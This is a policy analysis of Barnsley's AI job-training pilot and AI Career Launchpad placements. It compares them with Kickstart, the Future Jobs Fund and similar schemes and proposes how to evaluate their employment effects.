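Few local employers advertise for AI specialists. IT Jobs Watch's *AI Job Trends in Barnsley* (2026) counted 20 permanent technology vacancies in the town that mentioned AI in the six months to 14 March 2026, up from none a year earlier. The median salary among the seven that gave one was £80,000, which suggests that employers wanted experienced people. IT Jobs Watch's *Generative AI Job Trends in South Yorkshire* (2026) found two vacancies that mentioned generative AI in the six months to January, down from 15. These numbers are so small that one firm's recruitment could account for much of the change.

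For comparison, employers across South Yorkshire advertised 40,445 vacancies of all kinds in March 2026, with a median salary of £31,040. Notre Dame High School's *March Labour Market Information for South Yorkshire* (2026), which reproduces the figures for pupils, lists communication, teaching and management as the skills employers requested most.

National figures depend on what counts as an AI job. The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that 9.4% of adverts on the job site Indeed mentioned AI in late June 2026, up from about 2% in 2023. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that 2.2% of adverts required AI skills in 2025. Part of the gap is due to the later date, but an advert can also mention AI without requiring any knowledge of it. In the ten countries covered by *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026), between 75%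 and 85% of AI-related adverts were for scientific and technical jobs, which mostly require more than six months of training.

The government is much more optimistic. In March it forecast that jobs directly involving AI could grow from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million, although its press release gives the date as 2030 in one place and 2035 in another. Many of these would presumably be existing jobs that come to involve AI, which firms can fill by training their current staff. Amy Wilkinson, a marketing manager at Anderson Power Generation in Barnsley, took a ten-week Ignite AI course and then built the firm a new human resources system, which was a success for the company but did not create a vacancy for somebody like Aidan.

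Local businesses seem interested in AI. Prolific North's *AI is creating jobs at almost two-thirds of Yorkshire firms using it* describes a Lloyds survey in which 52% of firms in Yorkshire and the Humber said they used AI. Most of these said it had created jobs, but the firms were also fairly confident in the AI skills of their existing staff, and 55% planned to spend more on training them.

Beginners also face a weaker market for office work. The Decoder reports that hiring has fallen in many knowledge-based sectors even as mentions of AI have risen. This does not prove that AI caused the fall or that beginners suffered most. But Aidan's project shows how AI could reduce the hiring of beginners, because firms have often asked new recruits to answer routine emails and copy details into a spreadsheet.

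Launchpad learners should therefore search beyond jobs with AI in the title. Skills England's list of typical job titles includes digital operations technician, workflow solutions assistant and business process support executive. Skills England also gives a median salary of £52,874, but that figure covers a wider group of IT analysts, architects and systems designers, and a trainee should expect much less. An office or customer service job at a firm that wants to improve its systems may be a more realistic start.

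### Giving the curriculum away

Other colleges are unlikely to receive the free curriculum before the second half of 2027, when the first learners should finish. By then, parts of it will be out of date.

The apprenticeship was approved on 10 December 2025 and its assessment plan was revised on 22 May 2026, about two months after the first apprentices started, according to the version log in Skills England's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner* (2026). An earlier description of one skill named the automation products Zapier, Make and Power Automate, but the City & Guilds handbook of August 2026 refers only to types of tool, such as workflow automation platforms and conversational agents.

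Removing the product names was sensible, because a college has to teach with some product but can't know which one a learner's employer will use. IT Jobs Watch's *n8n Job Trends in Yorkshire* (2026) found one permanent technology vacancy in Yorkshire that mentioned n8n, another automation tool, in the six months to mid-August.

Aidan's method would stay useful for longer than instructions for any one tool. Another college could run the 50 enquiries, with personal details removed, and the separate set of emergencies through whatever software was current, then mark the results using Julie's rules. It would have to replace the screenshots, prices and step-by-step instructions, probably every year. The college's introductory course is a useful precedent because its flexible units let tutors change the content without waiting for a new qualification.

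The government has not said who will update the curriculum after its release, or whether other colleges may edit it. Those colleges would also need teachers who can use it. City & Guilds requires staff who teach the apprenticeship to have recent, hands-on experience of the subject, which they cannot get from free lesson plans.

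## Paid placements with local employers

The AI Career Launchpad depends on local firms to give its learners practical experience. The UK government says learners will gain this experience "while they learn", so they will probably split each week between the firm and the college. Firms that sign up get early access to people training in AI, through government-funded placements, and can test where AI saves them time.

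The government did not explain in August how a firm signs up, how many hours a trainee works, who the legal employer is, or whether "government-funded" means the whole wage. A small firm may not want another person on its payroll, even if the government pays the whole wage. Under the Future Jobs Fund, which paid for temporary jobs between 2009 and 2011, a social enterprise or other intermediary employed the workers in some areas, and the host only had to provide work and training (Fishwick, Lane and Gardiner, *Future Jobs Fund*, 2011). Barnsley College or a partner could employ Launchpad trainees in the same way.

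### Five decisions for a host employer

The steps below are an illustration, not official guidance. They are written from the point of view of Martin, who owns the invented heating firm where Aidan automated the replies to customers' emails.

Martin first has to choose a task for Aidan. He originally thought Aidan could "help us use AI", which would have left Aidan to find his own work in a business he didn't know. A good task comes up often enough to measure, and someone at the firm can catch mistakes before they reach a customer. The firm's 60 enquiries a week meet both conditions. Payroll is unsuitable because it is monthly, so Aidan would see it only three times in 12 weeks, and diagnosing boiler faults is unsuitable because mistakes would be dangerous.

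Next, Martin needs a supervisor for Aidan. He is out on jobs most of the day, so it has to be Julie, who runs the office and knows what a good reply looks like. She is also the busiest person there. Giving Aidan half an hour a day for two weeks, then an hour a week for ten weeks, would take her 15 hours. Martin agrees to answer the phones while they talk and promises not to cut her hours. Julie can't judge whether the software is secure, so Martin asks the college which tutor will check the technical side.

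The third decision is what Aidan can see. Customers' emails contain personal details, sometimes including the dates when a house will be empty. Martin gives Aidan a separate login to the enquiries mailbox, which he closes on Aidan's last day, and no access to payroll or the bank. Aidan builds the first version using old emails with the personal details removed. They also agree on what Aidan can show his tutors, because the college will probably want evidence of his work.

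Before Aidan changes anything, Julie times herself for a week. She does it again with the new system, including the time she spends checking and correcting drafts, and finds it saves her four hours a week. Martin compares minutes per email because the firm gets far more enquiries in October than in June, and any tool would seem to save time in a quiet month. He also records how long Aidan spends keeping the system running. If that is an hour a week, the net saving is three hours, and someone else will have to do that work once Aidan leaves.

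The last decision is whether to offer Aidan a job. If Julie's time costs £14 an hour, saving four hours a week is worth about £2,900 a year. Employing Aidan for 25 hours a week at the minimum wage would cost about £16,500. Martin can therefore justify the job only if Aidan has work beyond this one tool, such as the invoicing Martin had been thinking of hiring someone for. He should decide at least a month before the placement ends, so that Aidan has time to look elsewhere if the answer is no.

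### How placements go wrong

From 2020 to 2022, the government's Kickstart scheme paid for six-month jobs for people aged 16 to 24 on Universal Credit. *Kickstart Scheme* (2023), IFF Research's study for DWP of how the scheme worked in practice, found two problems that could easily recur in Barnsley.

Some placements had no real work. Employers had to create additional jobs, and some thought this meant inventing tasks that nobody at the firm had done before. The young people could often tell that the work was unnecessary, and tended to have a bad experience. The same could happen on the Launchpad if an employer asks a trainee to research AI tools and write a report that nobody will read.

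In other cases, employers hadn't thought about who would supervise the new recruit. IFF Research surveyed young people seven months after they started. Nearly all had received some training on the job, but only 24% had received help applying for other work. Just under a third had left early. Of these early leavers, 22% went because they had another job offer, so leaving early isn't always a failure. For 21%, the employer ended the job.

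A third kind of failure is more specific to AI and shows up only after the trainee has left, so the placement can look like a success on its final day. Suppose Aidan sets up the email system through his own account and doesn't write down the instructions. When the firm raises its prices in April, nobody knows where the system keeps the price list, so its drafts quote the old prices. After a week of correcting them, Julie goes back to typing replies herself.

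Martin can reduce this risk by opening every account in the firm's name and having Aidan write a page of instructions. For the final two weeks, Julie should run the system without Aidan's help, so that they still have time to fix anything she can't do alone, such as changing a price.

### What £400,000 could pay for

This illustration assumes that the £400,000 has to cover both teaching and wages, and that learners are at least 21 and work 25 hours a week, as on Kickstart. At the current minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, each learner would earn about £318 a week. A 12-week placement would cost about £3,800 in wages, and a 26-week placement about £8,300.

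| Learners | Budget for each | Left for teaching after 12 weeks' wages | Left for teaching after 26 weeks' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £20,000 | £16,200 | £11,700 |
| 100 | £4,000 | £200 | Nothing (£4,300 short) |

With 20 learners, the college could afford placements of either length and have plenty left for teaching. With 48, wages for 26 weeks would use up the whole budget. With 100, even the shorter placements would use almost all of it. If teaching cost £5,000 a head, which is a guess, the budget would cover about 45 learners on short placements or 30 on long ones.

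The real numbers could be lower, because placements have other costs. Employers' National Insurance and pension contributions can raise the wage bill by up to about 12%, although many small firms pay no National Insurance. Finding employers and checking on them also costs money. DWP's later assessment of results, *Kickstart Scheme* (2024), puts the average cost of a placement at £4,368 in wages, £1,692 in set-up payments to employers and £785 in administration. Adding those set-up and administration costs to the Launchpad's would reduce the estimates of 45 and 30 learners to about 35 and 25, though some of Kickstart's set-up money paid for training.

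Shorter hours would reduce the wages for each placement. A learner who worked two days a week (15 hours) for 26 weeks would earn about £5,000 and still be with the employer through half a year of changes. The government may also be paying the wages from another budget or expecting employers to contribute. Otherwise, a first group of a few dozen learners looks more likely than one of a hundred.

### What earlier subsidised jobs achieved

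Barnsley has a longer history with schemes like this than most towns. Stephen Houghton, then leader of the council, chaired the 2009 review that led to the Future Jobs Fund, and Barnsley was one of the seven areas where Fishwick and colleagues studied the fund. They estimated that 43% of participants got a job afterwards, mostly with the same employer. But they relied partly on an online survey that people who had done well were probably more likely to answer, and they had no matched comparison group to show how many would have found work anyway.

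DWP later made that comparison for both schemes. *Impacts and Costs and Benefits of the Future Jobs Fund* (2012) matched people under 25 who started in the first six months with similar claimants who did not take part. DWP used the same method for Kickstart but added school and college records. In both cases it followed people for two years and counted only jobs that the scheme was not paying for.

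| | Future Jobs Fund | Kickstart |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs started | About 105,000 | About 163,000 |
| Main employers | Public and voluntary sector | Private firms |
| Extra people in unsubsidised work after two years | 11 in every 100 | 11 in every 100 |
| Extra days of unsubsidised work per person over the two years | 12 | 16 |

An extra 11 people in work out of every 100 is a good result for an employment scheme. The number of extra days is small because similar people outside the scheme were finding ordinary jobs while participants were in their six-month ones. Future Jobs Fund participants took about 89 weeks to catch up. The Launchpad could have the same effect, since six months of training and placements leaves less time to look for work. Anyone who judged it after nine months could therefore wrongly conclude that it had failed.

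The Kickstart estimate may be too high. At two years, 65% of participants were in work, compared with 54% of the matched group. That group included people whom work coaches had never referred to the scheme, some of whom may have had problems that the records did not show. When DWP compared participants only with people who had been referred but never started, 59% of the comparison group were in work, which reduced the gap from 11 points to about six. The smaller estimate could be too low, because some of those people may not have started because they had found a better job. An effect of between six and 11 points seems reasonable.

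Kickstart helped people with few qualifications most. Among those qualified below Level 2, it raised the share in work by 17 percentage points, from a base of 29%. Among graduates it added three points, because 73% would have been working without it. This pattern could limit the benefit of the Launchpad's placements, because a course linked to Level 4 will probably attract people who already have some qualifications, and they may need a placement least. However, Kickstart jobs needed only basic training, and a placement that taught scarcer skills might do more for a well-qualified person.

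Longer placements also seemed to help more. People who stayed for four to six months gained about 12 points, compared with four for those who left within three months. Some of the early leavers were probably unsuited to their jobs, so this doesn't prove that a planned 12-week placement would do a third as much good as a 26-week one. But it is still a reason for the college to prefer fewer, longer placements if it has to choose.

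IFF Research found that three quarters of employers who had a young person complete the six months made at least one job offer. However, only 31% of the young people were in paid work with their Kickstart employer at seven months. The two figures are compatible because an employer could take several people and offer a job to only one, and many participants had already left.

### Jobs that would have existed anyway

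If Martin had been about to advertise for an office assistant and took a free trainee instead, the government would have paid for a job he would have created anyway. Neither DWP evaluation measured how often this happened.

For Kickstart, DWP assumed that half of the work participants did was additional, meaning that nobody would have done it without the scheme. The National Audit Office's *Employment support* (2021) reported that the department did not expect to be able to test this assumption. DWP asked employers to explain in their applications why their jobs were additional, but did not routinely check afterwards. The auditors, who examine government spending for Parliament, also warned that the risk of paying for jobs that employers would have filled anyway grew as the economy reopened in 2021 and hiring resumed.

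DWP's analysts estimated that the Future Jobs Fund's benefit to society would fall from £7,750 per participant to £5,350 if 45% of the extra time in funded jobs, and 20% of the extra time in later ones, displaced work that other people would have done. They took those percentages from earlier guidance, not from the scheme itself.

Whether a scheme appears worth the money can depend on how much of the work is assumed to be additional. DWP estimated that after two years Kickstart had returned £1.18 to society for every pound spent. If only 30% of the work was additional, the return fell to 83p, which is a loss. DWP projected a return of £3.15 after five years, but this relies on the effect on employment lasting. The Treasury got back about 27p in the pound after two years, and a projected 49p after five.

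Barnsley College could learn more about this than DWP did, because it will deal with far fewer employers. It could ask each employer before the placement whether it had planned a vacancy, then check a year later whether it had hired anyone for similar work. The later check would be more useful, because employers have a reason to give the answer that gets them a free trainee.

### The national Jobs Guarantee

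Barnsley's employers will be able to get free staff through DWP's Jobs Guarantee as well as the Launchpad. The Jobs Guarantee provides six-month jobs for 18- to 24-year-olds on Universal Credit. On 14 November 2026, DWP extended it to all of Great Britain from the end of the month. The government pays the full cost of 25 hours a week at the minimum wage and funds extra support to help people stay in work.

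To qualify, jobseekers must spend 18 months on Universal Credit and looking for work, according to the government's grant notice for the scheme, *Jobs Guarantee*. The wait will fall to 12 months in April 2027, according to Business Standard's *UK govt to expand youth job guarantee program amid rising inactivity* (2026). Young people leaving care will not have to wait, under a change DWP announced on 30 November in *Care leavers to be fast-tracked into work through guaranteed jobs scheme* (2026).

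The first participants started work in August, in six areas that did not include South Yorkshire. *Government's Jobs Guarantee turns promise into paycheques for young people* names Boots among the employers backing the scheme. Organisations in 25 areas will now find the jobs and match people to them. The government plans more than 90,000 jobs by 2029, which makes the scheme much bigger than the Launchpad. It is too new to have results, as the first participants will not finish their six-month placements until early 2027, about when the Launchpad's first learners begin.

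Kickstart's results suggest that the Jobs Guarantee could make more difference to each person it employs, because it is for the long-term unemployed. Only 29% of Kickstart's participants had been claiming Universal Credit for more than a year when a work coach referred them. The Jobs Guarantee would not normally help older people or those who have not spent months on benefits, but the Launchpad is open to both.

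An employer that needs extra help in a shop or warehouse would do better with the Jobs Guarantee, whose hours, pay and length are already settled. Martin would do better with a Launchpad trainee, because he wants someone who can build and test an email system and who has a tutor to ask when it goes wrong.

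## How to tell whether the schemes get people into work

The closest evidence on what Getting Job Ready with AI might achieve comes from South-West England, where a group of jobseekers took a course in digital and AI skills. FutureDotNow reports that 26% of them found work within four months, compared with 14% of people on the standard Restart Scheme, a DWP programme that gives Universal Credit claimants 12 months of help finding a job. If the course caused the whole difference, it got 12 more people into work for every 100 it taught. That would make it about as effective as Kickstart, which paid young people's wages for six months.

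### The South-West course

Participants took the course on top of their usual Restart support. According to FutureDotNow's *Essential Digital Skills & AI Employability Project*, the training organisation Cosmic taught it in Cornwall, Devon, Somerset and Wiltshire and based it on the charity's list of 25 digital work tasks. The course included tutor-led workshops, one-to-one coaching and supported practice. The government funded the project with a £156,945 grant, listed in *Digital Inclusion Innovation Fund*.

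Most of the 25 tasks are ordinary workplace computing, so even if the course worked, the coaching or the basic computer skills may have helped more than the AI. The Barnsley pilot is for people who already have basic skills, so it has less room to help by teaching those skills.

FutureDotNow led the project and Cosmic taught the course, so neither is a neutral judge of the results. FutureDotNow also wants every employment programme to include this kind of training. Its public summaries leave out how many people were in each group and how they were chosen. Anyone relying on the 26% would need to check the full report for these details.

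The charity told MPs that the project was "relatively small scale" (FutureDotNow, *Evidence for the Business and Trade Select Committee*, 2026). Cosmic's chief executive, Julie Hawker, told a conference that learners were twice as likely to get a job as "the control group" (FutureDotNow, *Event summary and key insights*, 2026). A control group usually means people left out at random, but the charity's other summaries refer only to "the standard programme" and do not mention random selection.

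Participants had to start by about 22 December 2025 to have a full four months to find work before Hawker announced the results on 22 April 2026. FutureDotNow's press release is dated 28 May 2025, but the year is almost certainly a mistake for 2026, because the grant required the project to finish by March 2026 and FutureDotNow last changed the report's page on 28 May 2026.

### What selection could do to the gap

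Suppose 200 people are on Restart, and 50 of them are keen to learn new skills. Of those 50, 13 would find work within four months with or without a course. Of the other 150, 15 would. That makes 28 of the 200, or 14%. If the 50 keen people volunteered for a course that taught them nothing useful, 26% of them would still find work, and the course would appear to have nearly doubled their chances.

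Selection in the South West was probably not that strong. Restart advisers may even have sent the people who were struggling most, in which case the course did more good than the figures show.

The Barnsley pilot selects its participants by design. Denise, the invented school administrator who suits it, would probably find work before Karl, the former forklift driver who could not email his CV, even without the pilot. Comparing participants with the average Barnsley claimant would therefore make the pilot look more effective than it is.

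People who were referred by a coach but never started are a better, though imperfect, comparison. DWP used this kind of group to check its Kickstart results. The Learning and Work Institute (2024) surveyed 635 such people for its evaluation of Restart and considered them useful but not a true control group.

### How many people a fair test needs

Even without selection, a small study can mislead by chance. If each South-West group had 50 people, 13 found work in one and 7 in the other, a difference of six. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary between samples, is √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 50 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 50), or about 7.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 12-point gap, runs from about minus 4 to plus 28 points, so the course could have done slight harm or a great deal of good.

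| People in each group | 95% interval around a 12-point gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | −4 to 28 points |
| 100 | 1 to 23 points |
| 200 | 4 to 20 points |
| 500 | 7 to 17 points |

These group sizes are only illustrations. The standard Restart group may have been much larger than the course, which would narrow the interval somewhat.

Researchers planning a study usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect. To detect a rise from 14% to 26%, they would need about 170 people in each group. To detect a rise from 14% to 19%, they would need about 860 in each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people required. If DWP drew a comparison group of many thousands from its own records, about 105 participants would be enough to detect the larger rise and about 480 to detect the smaller one.

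A larger sample does not remove selection bias. If a study compared 5,000 keen jobseekers who took the training with 5,000 reluctant ones who did not, its estimate would be precise, but it would combine the effect of the training with the effect of motivation.

### Attendance, confidence and job entry

The employment-support company Ingeus has taught far more people than the Barnsley pilot is likely to. *Tr-AI-ning that's fit for the future* reports that the company's AI Academy has trained 1,400 Restart participants in London and Manchester, in more than 600 sessions. It gives no figures for how many found work or how many attended all five sessions of the course.

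The company reports a rise of almost 98% in confidence, which could mean that the average score nearly doubled or that nearly everyone felt more confident. Either way, Denise could attend every session, feel much more confident using AI and still lose each job to somebody with more experience.

In 2017 and 2018, the British government tested Group Work, a 20-hour course in job-search skills and confidence that ran over one working week. Work coaches in five jobcentre districts identified people who were struggling with their job search, and the researchers offered places to 11,900 of them, chosen at random. Only 22% turned up on the first day, so Knight, Lloyd and colleagues (*Summary*) compared those who attended with similar people in the control group.

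Six months later, 92% of participants said the course had been useful. After a year, 57% were highly confident in their ability to look for work, compared with 45% of the comparison group. But only 23% were in paid work, compared with 20% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The course cost £886 for each person who completed it, which was more than the benefits the researchers could value in money.

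The course did help some people find work. Among those who began with little belief in their ability to cope with life's problems, 21% were in paid work after six months, compared with 11% of similar people who had not attended. The results were almost the same for people with signs of an anxiety disorder. These differences are plausible because the course aimed to build confidence, although researchers who examine many subgroups will find some differences by chance. The findings are a reason for the Barnsley pilot to record how confident people are at the start. If only the least confident benefit, coaches could offer them places first.

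### What a job rate shows without a comparison

Programmes often publish the share of their participants who found work. The *UKSPF intervention-level evaluation final findings report*, from the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government, covers nine projects for people who were neither working nor looking for work. About a month after the support ended, 35% of participants had a job. The researchers had no comparison group, so they judged whether the support had plausibly contributed, without claiming to have proved that it had.

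*New Futures pilots* (Egglestone, Bexon and colleagues, 2024) studied career-change projects in Edinburgh, Belfast, Tees Valley and Wales, where 280 of the 639 people who registered (44%) went on to start a new job. The Belfast and Wales projects trained people for the technology sector, and 78 of their 111 participants (70%) got jobs. Those participants were generally closer to getting work before they joined, so the 70% is limited evidence that the AI Career Launchpad will get people into work. Egglestone and colleagues planned a separate study to estimate how many participants would have found jobs anyway.

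These projects and the South-West course taught different people and counted jobs at different times, so their rates (35% and 70%, against 26%) can't be used to rank them. In a town where half of similar jobseekers find work within six months, a course with a 55% success rate has added very little. A course for people who have been unemployed for years might achieve much more with a rate of 20%.

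### What earlier job-search help achieved

DWP has a better estimate for a programme quite like the Barnsley pilot. Job Finding Support ran from January 2021 to January 2022 for people who had recently started claiming benefits. It offered a group session on job-search techniques and at least four hours of one-to-one help online, including mock interviews and advice on moving to a new industry. Participants were meant to finish within 20 working days, and the programme cost only £63 a head.

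DWP's *Job Finding Support programme* (2025) compared 9,857 early participants with similar claimants who had not been referred. It used propensity score matching, which uses each person's age, work history, benefit record and other details to estimate how likely they were to take part, then compares people with similar scores. A year after referral, 67% of participants were in work, compared with 59% of the matched group.

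The estimated effect, based on the comparison group, is eight percentage points, because most participants would have found work anyway. DWP could have claimed a success rate of 67% if there had been no comparison group.

The eight-point gain may be an overestimate, because the programme was voluntary and DWP's records do not measure motivation. DWP's analysts therefore also looked at everyone who had agreed to a referral, whether or not they started, and found a gain of three to four points. Only about a quarter of the people referred in those early months started, so an eight-point gain among them alone would have raised the average across everyone referred by about two points. The larger gain suggests that people who agreed to a referral were already more likely to find work, or that the referral itself helped them.

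Participants were also more likely than the matched group to join another DWP programme over the next two years (28% against 16%), so some of the benefit may have come from those programmes. DWP does not assume that the results would be the same outside the pandemic. But at £63 a head, even a small effect would have been good value, and the same could be true in Barnsley if the pilot costs as little.

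DWP also found a positive effect for Job Entry Targeted Support, which offered six months of fairly light help to people who had been unemployed for at least three months. In DWP's *JETS (Job Entry Targeted Support) Impact Evaluation* (2025), participants spent an average of 53 more days in payrolled work over two years than a matched group, at a cost of £823 per participant. DWP acknowledges that the estimate could be too high or too low, because the main comparison was with people who had been referred but had not started.

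These participants spent only 11 fewer days on out-of-work or low-income benefits, because people in low-paid jobs can still receive Universal Credit. If an evaluation of the Barnsley pilot counted only people who stopped claiming, it would miss many who had found work.

Research from other countries suggests that training takes time to improve people's chances of work. *What Works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the short run, but the effect was more positive two to three years after people finished. The gains were larger for programmes that built skills. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, which reviews evidence for British policymakers, also concluded that training can improve people's income and chances of getting a job, but it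 found only 71 evaluations it considered convincing among more than a thousand pieces of evidence.

### Jobs that somebody else would have got

An evaluation can also overstate a scheme's effect if participants and the comparison group are competing for the same jobs. Suppose 100 people in Barnsley take the pilot and 100 similar people do not, and 40 in each group would find work without it. If the pilot helps five participants get jobs that would otherwise have gone to five people in the comparison group, 45 participants and 35 of the comparison group find work. The evaluation would show a gain of ten percentage points, even though the total number in work is still 80.

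Bruno Crépon and co-authors tested for this kind of displacement in France, in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They studied a programme that helped young, educated jobseekers to find work. The share of eligible people who were offered help varied across 235 local areas, from none to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them. The researchers could then see what happened to people who weren't offered help when many of their competitors were.

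After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the advantage did not last, and it came partly from taking jobs that other jobseekers would have got, especially where jobs were scarce. Overall, the programme increased employment very little.

Barnsley's pilot could have the same problem, because better applications do not create vacancies, though they might help employers fill existing ones faster. The Launchpad is more likely to add jobs if its learners have skills that local firms cannot otherwise find. However, employers might use its subsidised placements instead of hiring staff.

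Both schemes are probably too small for researchers to measure displacement in Barnsley alone. Researchers could reduce the distortion by choosing a comparison group from another town, whose residents mostly apply for different jobs. To measure displacement, the government would have to run the pilot in many towns and vary the number of training places between them, as the French researchers did.

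### When each scheme should show results

If the pilot has an effect, it should appear early. If Denise learns to write a better application in October, she will probably get more interviews by Christmas. Employment may dip briefly first, since people on a course have less time to apply for jobs. Job Finding Support lowered employment for the first few months, even though most participants needed only a couple of weeks to complete it. Evaluators should therefore check the pilot after three months but not judge it until at least six.

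The Launchpad will take much longer to judge, because its learners, like people in earlier subsidised jobs, will need time to catch up with those who went straight into ordinary work. It would be fairer to judge it two years after learners start, which is early 2029 for the first group.

The UK government plans to release the curriculum once the programme is complete, which could be more than a year before anyone knows whether the training helped people find lasting work. Other colleges will have to decide whether to use the curriculum before then, but they could still learn from early results, such as how many learners dropped out and how many employers kept learners on.

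### What the AI Upskilling Fund requires

The government has set clearer rules for evaluation elsewhere in Tech Town. *Barnsley AI Upskilling Fund*, the notice for an £800,000 fund, requires every project to work with an evaluator appointed by DSIT. Projects must take part in interviews, help the evaluator recruit firms and workers, and supply monitoring data. The fund's four winners were announced in November, and their projects must finish by 30 September 2027.

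The notice also sets out what the government wants to learn, including whether firms keep using AI after the training and which methods reach people who would not normally sign up. The government has not published equivalent requirements or questions for the two job schemes, or named an evaluator. DWP has evaluated similar programmes before, so it may have unannounced plans to evaluate these.

The fund's rules could still be stronger. They do not require a comparison group, and they call for evidence of effects on "confidence, job quality, or access to higher-value or more secure work", so a project could meet that aim without showing that anyone had found a job. An evaluation of Fossu's project for 100 residents could also detect only a large effect on employment. But an outside evaluator can at least count people the same way across projects and report disappointing results.

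Simple counts can show how much a scheme is being used. *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* found that only 181 of the 327 businesses that won funding from an earlier government AI training scheme went on to claim it. The scheme awarded £381,096 of the £7.4 million originally set aside. DWP could publish similar figures for the Barnsley pilot now, showing how many people coaches have referred, how many have started and how many have finished.

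### A feasible evaluation of each scheme

The table sets out one way to evaluate the schemes. It is a proposal, not a description of anything the government has planned.

| | Getting Job Ready with AI | AI Career Launchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Suitable volunteers who wait six months for a place | Qualified applicants who do not get a place |
| Main measure | In paid work six months after the draw for places | In unsubsidised work two years after starting |
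| Other measures | Interviews, hours, earnings and confidence | Earnings, use of AI at work and apprenticeships started |
| People needed | About 340 to detect a 12-point effect | About 620 to detect an 11-point effect |
| Main results published | Spring 2028 | Summer 2029 |

For the pilot, a work coach would first check that a claimant was suitable and wanted to take part. If there were more volunteers than places, a computer would select at random who started straight away. The others would keep their usual appointments and could take the course six months later.

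If places are short, somebody has to wait, and a draw is no less fair than giving places to whoever asks first. Some coaches may still dislike leaving the choice to chance, especially when they know someone who badly needs help, so they could keep a few places outside the study for urgent cases. If there are places for everyone, there is no reason to make anybody wait, and DWP would need a matched comparison group instead.

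The evaluators should count everyone in the draw, including people who win a place and never turn up. *Technical report on the impacts of the trial*, which covers the Group Work trial, calls this "intention to treat". Counting everyone keeps the two groups alike but makes the effect harder to detect. If the course raised the job rate of those who attended by 12 percentage points, but only half of those offered a place attended, the difference between the whole groups would be six points, and the study would need about 610 people in each. To reduce the number of people who don't turn up, the draw should take place after people have agreed to take part and as close as possible to the first session.

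DWP could track whether people find work without relying on surveys, because it already receives payroll data from HM Revenue and Customs for evaluating employment programmes. That data would show earnings as well as job entry, so DWP could distinguish a full-time job from a single shift. Payroll records leave out self-employment, so DWP would need another source for that.

The people waiting could still use ChatGPT or DWP's own AI work assistant, so the study would measure what the course adds to the help people can already get for free, not the effect of using AI to look for work. That added effect is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more courses, but it may be smaller than the South-West figures suggest.

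One borough might not have 340 volunteers for a draw, and a draw would come too late for people who joined in 2026. For them, DWP could ask its Employment Data Lab, which did the Job Finding Support study, to find a matched comparison group. *Employment Data Lab analysis* used this method for Resurgo's Spear programme and estimated that participants spent between 7 and 13 more weeks in work over two years than they would have without it.

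But benefit records do not show who is good with computers but unsure about AI. Coaches in a nearby town such as Rotherham could ask a sample of claimants the same questions that Barnsley coaches use to choose participants. DWP could then compare Denise with someone a Rotherham coach would have sent on the pilot if it had run there.

The Launchpad is harder to evaluate because its first group will probably have only a few dozen learners. With 30 learners and 30 unsuccessful applicants, a study would probably detect only an effect of more than 30 percentage points, about three times the best estimate for Kickstart. Barnsley College could instead combine the results of several groups, including those at other colleges that adopt the curriculum, if they all collect the same information from the start.

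The college should also choose at random among the applicants who meet the entry requirements if there are more of them than places. If tutors pick the strongest candidates at interview, the people they turn down will not be a fair comparison. The college would need permission from all applicants, including those who do not get in, to share their details with DWP, so it should ask for this on the application form.

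The college would learn more from the first group by following up each learner than by calculating an average. It could report how many finished, how many stayed with their placement employer after the subsidy ended, what they earned and whether their work involved AI. If 12 of 30 learners had office jobs after a year and four of those jobs involved building or testing AI tools, that would not prove the Launchpad had caused any of it, but the next applicants could use the results to judge what kind of work to expect.

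DWP and the college should publish the main measure and the date for reporting it before they see any results. Otherwise, if the job rate is disappointing, they could publicise the rise in confidence instead. The results would also be useful to DWP's wider work on local employment support. According to the Learning and Work Institute, the department has commissioned reviews of what works and is considering an independent centre to promote that evidence. One review, on helping people to retrain, came out on 24 November 2026, early enough for Barnsley College to use it before the first Launchpad learners arrive.
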